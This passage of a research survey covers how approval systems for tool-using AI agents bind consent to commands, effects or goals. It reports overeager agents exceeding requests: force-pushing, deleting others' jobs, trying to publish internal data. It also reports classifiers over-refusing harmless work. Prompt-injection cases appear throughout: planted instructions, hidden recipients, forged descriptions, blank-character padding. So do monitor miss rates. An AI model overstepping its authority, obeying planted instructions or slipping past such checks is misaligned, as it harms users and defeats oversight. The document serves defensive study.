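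Reporting the needless refusals alongside the unsafe commits was right, and *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) also measures both. Even when a check runs immediately before execution, the state can change in between, so Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, requires the evidence behind an approval to be fresh and tied to the same effect at the moment of commit.

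### Saved plans

Terraform, a widely used program for managing servers and other infrastructure, can tie an approval to both the exact operations and their predicted effect. An engineer uses it to generate a plan, which lists the resources it would create, change or destroy, and saves the plan to a file for someone to review. When Terraform later applies that file, it carries out the planned operations without working out new ones. If its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made, it rejects the plan as stale.

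A saved plan for the accounts would name the 42 accounts to delete and include the version of the account list it was based on. The three new accounts would be safe because the plan doesn't name them, and the changed list would stop the plan anyway. But the plan would also stop if the only change was that two of the 42 accounts were already gone, the same needless refusal that snapshot locking produces. And because Terraform compares the plan with its own record, this check can miss a change made directly on a server until Terraform updates the record.

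*LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against formally verified rules, similarly ties a user's confirmation to the exact proposal and to a numbered revision of the state, and accepts each confirmation only once. The revision covers only the state that the permission depends on, so unrelated changes need not cancel the approval.

### Running the command before approving it

Many commands have no dry run. Coding agents often work through shell commands, and a short command can start scripts that do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter checked the command's text but missed its effect.

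*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two copies of a software project. In both, the user asks the agent to delete the old build files and rebuild the program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` tool follows instructions in a file called the Makefile. The "clean" instruction deletes the folder of build files in one copy, but deletes the source code and the project's history in the other.

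An approver who sees only the request and the command can't tell these projects apart. If the approver permits the command with probability *p*, the decision is right in the harmless project with probability *p* and right in the harmful one with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities always add up to 1, so being more cautious only exchanges one error for the other. Zhang, Xia and colleagues prove a general version of this for any rule that relies on the approval record alone. The EffectMatch study tested a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 38 such pairs. It permitted 8 of the harmless runs and stopped 30 of the harmful ones, so 38 of its 76 decisions were correct, the half that this argument implies.

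Staged execution avoids this by running the command in an isolated copy and deciding afterwards whether to keep the result. In Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, the agent works inside a container, an isolated software environment with no network access. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, then runs the command, holding back the output and recording the command's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a process. From this record it writes an effects report for an approver. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

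The raw record of one command can be tens of kilobytes long, and most of it is routine. Caper's report keeps lasting changes to files, attempted network connections, the command's output, and reads of passwords and other protected data. It shows the changed lines in small text files. In one set of tests, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.

In another example, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. The command did the migration but also dropped three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because data appeared to have been lost. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

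### How well staged execution worked

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to carry out an ordinary request causes a specific harm, such as leaking a password. With Caper, 6.7 per cent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8 per cent for each of six existing systems and 19.7 per cent with no approval at all. These figures reflect the researchers' corrections to what they considered errors in SABER's scoring. Under the original scoring, the figures were 9.0 per cent for Caper and at least 16.0 per cent for the others.

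Caper's caution reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent safely completed, from 57.4 per cent without any approval to 48.6 per cent. With Caper, more of the remaining tasks ended in a refusal or a question to the user.

For the second set, the researchers extended the tasks from Zhong and colleagues' study of file misuse. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file nobody mentioned. Each has a safe twin with the same request, files and command but without the harmful instruction in the tool, so blocking a twin is always a mistake. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3 per cent with the existing systems. Caper blocked one of the 102 safe twins.

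The twins also made it possible to compare kinds of evidence. The approver always saw the conversation and the command. In some conditions it also saw a language model's prediction of the command's effects, based on the command and the files it referred to. In others it also saw Caper's report of the observed effects.

| Evidence added to the conversation | Dangerous tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
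|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects, without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Four tasks were harmed when the approver saw predicted effects and eight when the approver saw observed effects, a difference too small to show that prediction is safer. The benefit of observing effects was that the approver let many more of the harmless twins run. With predictions, the approver still blocked more than half of them, including every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read.

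The last row shows that the wording of the description matters a lot. Without the changed lines, an overwritten file appears only as a file whose size has changed, and the number of harmed overwriting tasks rose from 3 to 10. The number for deletions hardly changed.

The approver in these tests was a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the rates don't show how well a human administrator would do with the same reports. They also depend heavily on the model. With a weaker approver, reporting observed effects cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9 to 4.9 per cent, but a third of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

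The dangerous tasks may also have been unusually easy to judge from their effects. An approver that saw only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request, allowed harm in one task and blocked no twins. Replacing source code with the comment "removed" looks wrong whatever the request was, but an approver can't judge the deletion of an inactive account from its effects alone, because they look the same whether the owner has left the company or is on leave.

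### Staging the work until the end

Caper asks for a decision after every command. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that collects all the agent's changes in a separate layer until the user reviews them at the end. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. Only the user can make the changes permanent.

The agent noticed and undid the hidden damage in eight of 11 tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. All three changes were still pending, so the user could reject them.

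The 35.3 per cent in the comparison with Caper is the rate for YoloFS, and the lowest rate among the other existing systems was 62.7 per cent. The YoloFS figure may overstate the permanent damage, because Wu and colleagues scored the state that YoloFS would hand to the user, before any review. The comparison does show that the agent was an unreliable judge of its own work. It undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing ended in harm.

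YoloFS also lets a user give standing approval for an effect, through a rule that covers a file or folder no matter which command tries to use it. By contrast, when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked to edit one file with `sed -i`, it offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its success rate was almost the same. Codex also averaged 0.4. It ran commands in a restricted environment and asked only when a command had to leave it.

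### What staging can miss

A harness can discard a changed file, but it can't take back a sent email. Caper avoids this problem by cutting off the network and reporting which connections the process attempted and which files it had read beforehand. This doesn't help when the command is meant to change something on another machine. For example, if the company's account system runs elsewhere, the harness can't test an account deletion in a copy of the agent's container, because the accounts aren't in it.

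The account system would have to hold the change itself. EffectMatch does this with databases that support transactions, which are groups of changes that the database can keep or cancel as a whole. It runs the call in a transaction, lists every write, and compares the list with the approved outcome. In the invoice example, the database automatically adds a notification whenever an invoice changes. The approval doesn't cover the notification, so EffectMatch cancels both the invoice change and the notification.

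EffectMatch locks the tables while it checks, so nobody else can change them. This is practical for a check that takes milliseconds, but if the harness kept the transaction open while the administrator read 42 names, her colleagues couldn't update any account. When a person has to decide, the harness would need to release the tables and check the effect again later, which brings back the gap between approval and execution.

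When a remote service can't hold a change before it takes effect, EffectMatch reads the result afterwards. It can then stop the agent from building on the change, but can't reverse it. In tests on GitHub, it detected all 40 altered issue titles and blocked the next step, but the altered titles stayed in place.

A staged run can miss delayed effects. The hook in Wang's Git test ran during the commit, so a staged run could have shown the added notes before anyone approved them. But a command can also plant a script or schedule a job that does nothing until later. The instructions to Caper's approver mention such cases, and if the agent later runs the planted script itself, that command gets its own report. No report precedes a job that the operating system starts at night, because the agent didn't issue that command.

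Commands can also behave differently from one run to the next. This is less of a problem for Caper, which keeps the result of the run that the approver examined, than for a dry run followed by a real run. If a command deletes ten inactive accounts chosen at random, the dry run might list different accounts from those the real run deletes, and a second dry run just before execution wouldn't help. A malicious program might also detect that it is in a test environment and wait. Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts in this way.

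All of these designs depend on a complete record of changes. When EffectMatch can't confirm that it has observed every change within its boundary, it classes the result as indeterminate rather than successful. Its developers tested it without this protection by leaving one unapproved write out of the observed effects. In all 20 runs, the incomplete list matched the approval and the database kept the extra write.

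A description that lists only changes leaves out reads, because reading changes nothing in the files or the database. YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, since no rollback can undo the reading of a secret, and Caper reports reads of protected data. Exporting the whole staff directory to the agent's own conversation deletes no accounts, so its recorded effect *E* would be empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the subset test would permit the export under an approval to delete 42 accounts.

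## Approving the goal

A harness can apply the intent test only if it has a record of the goal. Writers on agents use "intent" to mean several things that such a record might describe.

### Four things called intent

The administrator's purpose is to lower the licence bill. Her request is "Remove the accounts of people who have left." The request is narrower than the purpose because it names only one way to lower the bill. It also leaves out limits that she takes for granted. She would object to losing the account of someone on parental leave, but she didn't think to mention it. The agent also has an aim, in the sense that its steps work towards some result, which may be a lower bill or just an empty list and a task marked as complete.

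Of these four, software can read only the words directly. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore defines intent by what the request contains, not by the user's state of mind. It calls the request as stated the "expressed intent" and the software's reading of it the "inferred intent". The software can infer the wrong intent, for example by reading "people who have left" as "people who have not logged in for 90 days".

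The agent's aim is a poor guide to what the person approved, even when the aim is good. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It might be too eager to help, misjudge what the action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted, or pursue a goal of its own. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow. One user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

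### Why bind an approval to the goal

The administrator doesn't care about the command's exact wording, and the 42 names matter to her only because she thinks they belong to employees who have left. People favour intent binding mainly for this reason. The intent test is the only one of the three that gives a reason to protect the employee on leave.

A goal also stays the same when the method changes. If the `accounts delete` command stops working and the agent has to use a web page instead, the administrator's approval of the command is useless, but she still wants the leavers' accounts removed.

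Zhu and Wang add the argument that permission to take an action isn't enough to justify it. A company may let its agent both read and export records, because different tasks need each. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the agent has permission to export them all, but the request gives it no reason to. The same export would be fine if the user had asked for one. Anthropic found something similar when it tested a checking model that received the agent's tool calls without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

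Sometimes the goal is the most specific thing a person can approve. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a buyer who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. No checkout at that price exists when the buyer gives the instruction, and the buyer may be asleep when one becomes available. In advance, they can approve only a description of the checkouts they would accept.

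A harness can enforce a goal by turning it into constraints that ordinary code checks, or by using a language model to check whether each action fits the request.

### Open and closed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases that AI agents make on people's behalf, takes the first approach. It records approvals in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a closed and an open form of each.

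A closed mandate approves one finished checkout. The merchant signs a record of the checkout, and the buyer sees it on a screen that no language model controls, then signs too. The mandate contains a digest of the merchant's record, so a different basket or price would not match the digest. This resembles the dynamic linking that European law requires for bank payments.

An open mandate approves conditions that a later checkout must meet:

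1. The agent works out what the buyer wants, drafts the constraints, and repeats back what it thinks it should buy.
2. The buyer confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, which produces the signed open mandates. These include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. When the agent finds a suitable checkout, it signs closed mandates for it with its own key, without asking the buyer.
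4. The agent sends the open and closed mandates to the companies involved. The merchant checks the items, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment.

AP2 requires these checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, even if the merchant otherwise uses a language model. According to its documentation, trust can't rest only on interpreting a language model's ambiguous output, a principle it calls "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action." A language model still interprets the buyer's wishes in step 1, and the specification doesn't prescribe how. As a safeguard, the buyer reads the result before signing.

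AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines constraints on merchants and items. For each thing the buyer wants, the mandate lists the acceptable items and a quantity. The checkout must supply every quantity exactly and contain nothing else. In the document's example, the buyer wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A checkout with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does one with only the red shoes. The subset test for effects would accept the red shoes alone. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds payment constraints, including the amount, the payee, and a total budget for repeated purchases.

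The rule against using an open mandate twice looks weaker because it relies on the shopping agent to comply, and AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker. The agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection of its first attempt. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the gateway marks each approval as used instead.

### A purchase that meets every constraint

The sample checkout in AP2's documents is for one pair of gold shoes in a women's size 9, at $199 with standard shipping. Suppose a buyer wants these shoes for a wedding on Saturday. On Monday they cost $240, and she tells her agent to buy them for the wedding if the price falls to $200 or less. The agent drafts open mandates with these constraints, and she signs them:

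- exactly one pair of this model in this size
- from this merchant
- for a total of no more than $200
- before the end of Thursday

On Thursday the price falls to $199. The agent prepares a checkout with five-day standard shipping. The merchant confirms that the item and quantity are correct and that its own name is on the list. The payment company confirms that $199 is within the cap. Every signature is valid, but the shoes arrive on Tuesday, three days after the wedding.

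Other checkouts that the agent might have assembled on Thursday show how the constraints and the purpose can come apart in both directions.

| Checkout | Meets the constraints | Serves the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $199 in total, with free overnight delivery | yes | yes |
| $199 in total, with five-day delivery | yes | no |
| $207 in total, with overnight delivery | no | yes, if she would pay $7 more |
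| Two pairs for $398, with five-day delivery | no | no |

Measured against what she wanted, the second row is a false permit and the third a false refusal, though every check worked as designed. "For the wedding" was in her request but not in the mandate, and the two constraints defined for checkouts can't specify a delivery date. AP2 lets developers define new constraints, each with its own evaluation rule, and a "deliver by" constraint would have prevented this failure. It wouldn't help if the shoes arrived on Friday after the office had closed for the weekend.

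The cap also doesn't reflect the buyer's preference for a lower price. Checkouts at $199 and $120 both pass, so an agent that stops at the first acceptable offer can overpay without breaking any constraint.

Some requests are hard to turn into constraints. Another example in AP2's documentation is a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to write as a constraint, but for the item check someone has to decide which seats count as near the stage and list them. If the merchant isn't sure it can meet a request, it can require the buyer to come back and confirm.

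### Certificates made from a request

Zhu and Wang apply the same idea to tools in general. A gateway derives a short-lived "intent certificate" from the user's request, using fixed rules, a language model or both. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request justifies (such as reading, creating or deleting), the records the agent may touch, limits on the effect, and an expiry time. If a user asks for a new entry for yesterday with the amount 23.50, the certificate does not cover a call with the amount 2350.

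The gateway first uses the certificate to hide the tools that the request doesn't justify, so the agent can't select them in the ordinary way. It then checks the arguments and predicted effect of each call against the certificate. Only the user's own message can grant authority. If an attachment contains the words "export all records", the agent may try to obey, but the gateway will block the export.

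Zhu and Wang set out what has to hold for this to keep the agent within the request. Let *R* be everything the request allows, as someone independent of the system would write it down, and let *K* be everything the certificate allows. An action that runs is sure to lie within *R* if three conditions hold:

- Every call passes through the gateway.
- *K ⊆ R*, so the certificate is no broader than the request.
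- The real effect of a call never exceeds the effect that the gateway predicted.

If the second or third condition fails, the agent still can't exceed the permissions the company had already given it, but this is a weaker guarantee. It doesn't protect any accounts if the agent has permission to delete all of them.

The administrator's request doesn't name any accounts. For deletions, Zhu and Wang rule out wildcards and require the user to confirm the specific targets before a certificate is issued. The first certificate would therefore let the agent find and list the accounts, and a second would let it delete the 42 that she confirmed. The second certificate is in practice an approval of an effect, and it covers the account of the employee on leave.

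To test the design, they ran 34 invented tasks three times on each of three language models, which wrote the certificates and proposed the calls. Of the 306 runs, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request. None of those 198 runs completed an unsafe action, but the gateway accepted 40 unsafe proposals as drafts for a person to review. In 24 of these, the agent had inflated an amount, and the certificate's limits were missing or too loose to stop it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description had led the agent to propose creating a record, which the certificate allowed.

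The absence of completed unsafe actions can't be attributed to the certificates, because the study had no comparison runs without them and the underlying gateway already held back risky changes as drafts. In a separate test with scripted calls, the gateway alone also completed no unsafe actions. The certificates were supposed to add refusal before a draft existed, but they failed to do this in 20 per cent of the runs.

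The other 108 runs were ordinary tasks, and none finished without review. Thirty-six produced a draft, and 67 failed because the model's tool call was malformed, so the certificates were probably not the main obstacle to completing the tasks.

In a test with 55 requests, the models correctly identified the kind of action in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but the exact records it covered in only 18 to 58 per cent. Getting the records wrong would give the administrator a certificate that correctly says "delete" but covers the wrong accounts.

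Zhu and Wang also rescored the recorded runs under stricter rules for the certificates' limits. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, and useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. They wrote these rules after seeing the failures, so the rules may not work as well on new tasks. They also wrote the tasks and the correct certificates themselves, so their own reading of each request served as *R*.

### Asking a model whether the action fits

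In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic built the mode after finding that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The user's fixed permission rules apply first. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder then go ahead without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

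The original classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and left out tool results because they might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions. The current version also receives the project's standing instructions and, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, a report on whether any such work exists.

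Without tool results, the classifier in the accounts example would receive the administrator's request and the command `accounts delete --inactive-days 90`, but not the dry run's list of 42 accounts. It might account for the possibility that an inactive user still works at the company, but it couldn't find the account at risk. Caper's approver, by contrast, reads a report of what the command did. A developer can now attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier, so a company could supply each account holder's employment status.

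The classifier's instructions distinguish actions the user authorized from actions merely related to the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. This is stricter than intent binding, which lets the agent choose the means.

Anthropic's rules for lifting a block are stricter still, and require the user to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, a force-push replaces the history of a shared branch, and "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block because it doesn't say which branch. The approval normally covers one action. By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from deleting any lasting resource that the agent didn't create in that session and the user didn't name, so the administrator would probably have to name the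 accounts before auto mode let the agent delete them. For destructive actions, auto mode and intent certificates both fall back on approval of a specific change.

The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". A limit lasts until the user lifts it, even if the agent judges that a condition has been met. But the classifier has to find the limit in the conversation each time, and the message that contained it can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. The documentation recommends writing any limit that must hold as a fixed rule.

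When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instructions as if a user had written them, so the first agent's own aim can look like the user's request. The classifier therefore reviews the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

### How often auto mode is wrong

In Anthropic's first published figures, a fast first check, set to lean towards blocking, missed 6.6 per cent of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check of the actions the first had flagged cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17 per cent.

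The 17 per cent is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had written "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as approval for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

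Newer figures appear in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Test | Size | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First figures: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | |
| First figures: invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | |
| First figures: employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | | 0.4% |
| August 2026: dangerous commands planted in a study | 1,053 | 11% | |
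| August 2026: attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | not stated | 7% | |

Before the improvements, the classifier missed 12 per cent of the attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Part of the later test used attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Among these, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

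The later rates are lower, but they don't show that the 17 per cent rate has fallen. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 actions came from an agent trying to do what the user wanted. The Apollo attacks were synthetic, and Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in real use. It didn't publish a new figure for how often harmless actions are blocked. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included at least one block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

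Auto mode did much worse in an outside test, missing 81 per cent of the risky actions across 128 scenarios with ambiguous permissions, according to a secondhand account in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. The figure therefore reflects both which actions Anthropic chose to have reviewed and how well the classifier judged them.

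### A proxy and an opinion

The basic objection to both approaches is that a constraint is only a proxy for the goal, as in the example of the late shoes, and a model's verdict is only an opinion about it. Yet all three systems depend on someone's interpretation of the request, and they differ in when that interpretation happens and whether the person sees it.

| | Who interprets the request | When | Does the person review it? | What checks the action |
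|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2's open mandate | The shopping agent | Before approval | Yes, before signing | Fixed code |
| Zhu and Wang's certificate | Rules, a model or both | After the request | Not necessarily | Fixed code |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The classifier | At each reviewed action | No | The classifier |

Supporters of constraints can reply that the buyer saw this proxy and signed it. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each party agreed to, which a model's verdict can't do. Constraints also limit the damage when a purchase meets them but not the buyer's purpose. The buyer has spent no more than $200 on one pair of shoes, and under the terms of the sample checkout she can return them within 30 days. This reply is weaker for a deletion, which may be impossible to undo. It also assumes that the buyer will notice if a constraint is missing, which is harder than noticing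 that a listed one is wrong.

The objection to judged intent is that a verdict can change with the model, the wording of the request or the length of the conversation, and a merchant has no way to verify it. Anthropic replies by comparing the classifier with the person it replaces, who is also giving an opinion. In the August study, the classifier blocked far more of the planted commands than the paid testers did. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. However, a model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work involved.

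Another argument for a judge is that it can object to something nobody thought to list. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. But Anthropic's written rules already tell the classifier to block sending internal data outside the company, so the block reflects a listed constraint as well as judgement. Anthropic has since stopped relying on the classifier's reading of consent for some decisions. The classifier should now never approve leaks of code or secrets, whatever the user says. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

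## Which of the three a person can judge

The administrator approved the deletion after reading a list of 42 names. Under literal binding, the harness recorded only the command, not the names. Nobody had deceived her, but her approval didn't protect the effect she had judged from that list.

### The display and the binding

A binding protects only what the approver understood, so the harness should bind exactly what it shows. If the screen shows something that isn't bound, like the 42 names, it can change after the approval without causing a refusal. The person also agrees, without seeing it, to anything that is bound but not shown. Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of showing fewer arguments to a simulated approver. When the screen showed only the payee and the amount, 20 per cent of attacks got through, compared with 6 per cent when it showed every argument. The gateway bound all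 the arguments in both cases, but the shorter screen didn't show an added email recipient or a changed message.

Different calls must also look different to the person approving them. In the same researchers' test of the Model Context Protocol, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another had identical approval text, and both ran after an "accept".

A description written by the agent can't meet these requirements. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for agents that work in a web browser, explains why. Many confirmation screens build their description of an action from a label that the web page controls and text that the model wrote, and an attacker may influence both. The person approves if the description fits what they asked for, so the attacker only has to pair a harmful action with a harmless description. The paper proposes computing the description from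 the instruction the user typed and the action's true parameters, such as its target, recipient and amount. The description would then appear in a part of the browser that the page can't alter.

The agent's description of its command can mislead even when there is no attacker. Suppose the agent has mistaken inactive users for people who have left, and describes its command as "removing the accounts of people who have left". The description matches the agent's conclusion, so it repeats the mistake that the administrator needs to catch.

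### Cards built from the call

In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and describes everything about the email except the copy. The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that the gateway had built from the call, with both recipients in the title.

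The card follows rules that make it hard for an agent to hide anything:

- The title lists every recipient, account, file path and web address in the call.
- Each value appears in quotation marks with its type.
- Argument names chosen by the agent stay in their own section, so an argument called "Verified by client" can't pass for one of the gateway's own labels.
- The card replaces invisible characters with a visible marker. In one attack, the agent put 3,000 blank characters in front of a command that downloads and runs a script.
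- The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

The full experiment used 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled them. Given only the agent's description, the models caught 30 per cent of the attacks and refused none of the harmless requests. Given the card, they caught 98 per cent of the attacks and refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests. Most of those refusals came from the test materials, which used strings such as "report placeholder" in place of real message text. The models cited the placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the refusal rate would be about 2 per cent, though a fuller card still gives any approver more to object to.

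When the models read the agent's text, they never caught hidden recipients, forged descriptions or padding, because the text contained no trace of them. With the card, they caught all three every time. Their lowest detection rate with the card was 88 per cent, when an attacker had replaced a value with a plausible one. The card shows the new value accurately, but the approver has to know that it is wrong. Approvers have the same difficulty with a name on a deletion list.

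Kodathala and colleagues tested no human approvers, as they acknowledge, so none of this is evidence about people, who may not read every line of a short card as language models do. The researchers also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. Forged descriptions succeeded against that approver 54 per cent of the time with or without the card, and removing the explanation cut the figure to 5 per cent. For the 15 language models, removing it made almost no difference. Nobody knows whether a tired administrator is more like the simulated approver or the language models, so I would leave the explanation off.

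A card built from the 90-day command would display the number 90 and no account names. It would stop an agent from lying about the command, but the administrator would still have to work out what the command does.

### What current systems ask people to approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Of these, 15 let a person approve or refuse actions while the agent runs. Most of the 15 request approval for one command or tool call at a time, so in practice an approval is usually read literally, as covering the exact command.

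Approval requests vary a lot in how much information they give. By default, ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus ask whether to allow an action and give almost no context. Claude Code shows the raw command, which an engineer may be able to judge but most other people can't. For file edits, it shows a diff (the lines that will change), so the person sees the effect. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of a plan before it starts and of the finished code changes at the end. The plan is closer to a goal because it leaves many details open. Gemini CLI and Codex also ask for broader permissions, such as acting outside a restricted environment.

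Wang and colleagues point out that diffs and plans, the most informative displays, accompany the rarest kinds of approval. The most common kind usually comes with a single line of raw command. Their survey relies on public documentation, so it could have missed details of how the products work. It also found that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but auto mode now leaves many such decisions to its classifier.

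Uninformative prompts appear in reports of actual damage. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 reports of file misuse and found that user review had failed in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files (some reports involved both). One such command was `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

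### Showing people the consequence

Even an accurate display of one call can leave out what makes it harmful. In the main example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and fills `report.csv` with the individual invoice rows, then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the call is harmful because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

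The researchers built an interface for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact pending call, and adds a sentence linking the call to earlier events, which explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The interface leaves the person to decide whether this would violate the restriction, and lets them open the logged events behind the sentence.

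The study compared the ledger with three simpler interfaces. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, used one interface and made 12 decisions, six on harmless requests and six on requests that broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time |
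|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a composed consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last two rows contain identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organizing the evidence. Adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the composed consequence, with a 95 per cent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that composing the consequence reduced unsafe approvals. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger, though the interval for time only just excludes zero.

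The larger drop, from 55.0 to 32.5 per cent, came from giving people more facts. However, the third interface added the restriction and the log together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The volunteers were also reviewing someone else's task, so those who saw only the description or the arguments may not have known a rule that a real user would remember setting. That could have inflated the first two rates.

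The ledger didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress such a chain too much.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary use. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and the rates in the table still held, switching from the short description to the ledger would prevent about three unsafe approvals and add about 58 refusals of legitimate requests. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because people who rarely see violations tend to stop looking for them.

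### The monitor behind the sentence

The volunteers saw consequence statements that the researchers knew to be correct. In real use, software has to produce these statements, and the rule about who writes the description still applies. The ledger's monitor records the agent's calls and their effects, and never reads the agent's own account. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to every input the agent had used and to those inputs' own sources, so `report.csv` stays linked to the raw rows. The monitor compares the pending action with the user's restriction and classifies it as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

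The researchers gave the monitor 120 scripted cases in which the next action broke a restriction. It detected 107 of them (89.2 per cent), missed seven, and classed six as unknown. On 120 matching harmless cases, it raised five false alerts and classed two as unknown. It detected 95 per cent of the violations visible in the call itself and 86 per cent of those that depended on earlier steps.

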